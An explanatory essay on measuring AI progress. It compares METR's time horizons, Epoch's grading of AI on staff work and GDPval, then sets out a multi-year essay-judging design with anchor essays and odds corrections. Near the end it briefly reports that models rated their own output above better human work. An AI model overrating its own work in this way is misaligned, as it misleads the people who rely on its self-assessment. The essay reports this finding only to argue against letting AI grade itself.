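*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure of progress, the 50% time horizon, which doesn't involve asking judges which work they prefer. Researchers time people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, have an AI attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If an AI completes most one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour ones and few of the ten-hour ones, its time horizon is four hours.

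*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, horizons would grow nearly sixfold in the nine months between the judging and publication of the contracts answers. Legal answers may not improve as fast, but AI capabilities can change considerably before a study appears.

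Unlike a win rate, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, but researchers need longer tasks to measure it as it grows. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people much longer than the original ones. The longest horizons therefore depend on how accurate those estimates are. An AI with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success fails half the time on tasks of that length, which may be too often for an employer.

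Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading rubric. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude's score rose 17 points, though the two scores are comparable only if the tasks and grading stayed the same. Still, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

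| Measure | AI work compared with | What decides the result | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | A professional's work on the same task | Professionals' preferences | Yes, but style could reveal the source |
| METR's time horizon | The time people need for the task | Mostly whether the solution works | Hardly necessary |
| Epoch's test | The standard for its employees | Grading by hand against a rubric | Best treated as unblinded |

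Epoch presents its test as grading against a standard, not as a blinded comparison with its employees' work. Graders who know that an AI made a chart may be stricter with it, especially if they make such charts for a living. But graders who do this work also know what it is for, which an outside judge might not. Knowing that an AI did the work could have led graders to lower the scores by a few points, but that probably doesn't explain why every model failed on every task.

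The three measures can all be right, because they ask different questions. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an employee's work must meet all of them. A model that meets each requirement 82% of the time, independently of the others, will average 82% on the rubric but meet all ten only about 14% of the time:

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

A model that meets each of ten requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten about 1% of the time. In a blinded comparison, the same model could still beat a human whose work also missed some requirements. Similarly, in Hong's results, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center but did not reach the standard for employees.

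The tasks also differ. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its tests useful, although the models were making rapid progress on software tasks. GDPval's prompts supply most of the context, while Epoch's tasks require the model to find it. GPT-5 did worse with shortened prompts, which suggests that this difference matters.

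A rapid rise on one measure therefore doesn't imply an equally rapid rise on the others. Even two models from the same date can score about the same on one measure and differ on another. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is another reason not to let an AI grade itself.

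### A design that could measure a trend

The history department could measure progress by repeating its essay study and keeping most things the same. Before the first round, it would collect 60 questions and have students write an essay on each, under supervision and without AI. It would reuse these questions and essays in every round, and keep them off the internet and away from AI companies.

Each year, the newest AI model would write one essay per question, using the same prompt, tools and word limit. An old prompt may work poorly with a new model, so the department could also run a second test in which someone has one day and $100 to get the best essays they can from each model. It would report the two results separately.

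The judges would also read the essays that models wrote in earlier rounds. These essays serve as *anchors*. Since they haven't changed, any change in how often they beat the students' essays must come from the judges or from chance. Saving the essays is better than running an old model again, because the company may have altered or withdrawn the model.

Half of the judges would return each year and get questions they haven't seen before. If returning and new judges assess the anchors similarly, a change in the results is unlikely to come from recruiting a different kind of judge.

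Suppose the department tests model A in 2026, B in 2027 and C in 2028, with these win rates against the same student essays:

| Round | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | — | — |
| 2027 | 40% | 67% | — |
| 2028 | 33% | 60% | 82% |

If the department had tested only the newest model each year, it would have reported 50%, 67% and 82%. But model A's essays did worse every year, so the judges had become harder on them. To correct for this, we can compare the odds within each round:

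- In 2027, B's odds against the students were 2 to 1 and A's were 2 to 3. B's odds were three times as high.
- In 2028, C's odds were 9 to 2 and A's were 1 to 2. C's odds were nine times as high.

Since A's odds were even in 2026, the judges of 2026 would have given B odds of 3 to 1 and C odds of 9 to 1. The corrected win rates are therefore 50%, 75% and 90%, each 1.10 above the last on the Bradley–Terry scale. The uncorrected win rates rise by only 0.69 and then 0.81 on that scale, so using them would have understated each year's progress.

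The correction assumes that the judges became equally hard on all AI essays. If they had only learned to recognise phrases that A often uses, the correction would exaggerate the progress of B and C. B's odds were three times A's in both 2027 and 2028, which is some evidence that the judges' attitudes to the two models changed equally. To check the assumption for C, the department could ask the judges, after they finish judging, who they think wrote each essay. If they recognise C's essays much less often than A's, the correction is probably too large.

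The uncorrected figure of 82% is still useful to the department as a measure of how often lecturers in 2028 prefer C's essays to the students'. The corrected figure of 90% is better for measuring how much the AI has changed.

Three rounds would show the direction of the trend more clearly than any change in its speed. With 300 independent comparisons per model in each round, B's lead over A would be 1.10, with a margin of error of about 0.33. The difference between the two yearly gains would have a margin of about 0.5, so progress could slow or speed up by nearly half undetected. The real margins would be wider because the same judges and questions recur.

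Finally, the department would check outcomes in the same way each year. Suppose a historian who doesn't know who wrote each essay looks up every quotation, and finds at least one false quotation in 6 of the 60 student essays, 24 of A's, 22 of B's and 21 of C's. The lecturers' preference for the AI's essays would have grown quickly over the three rounds, while those essays had become only slightly more reliable.
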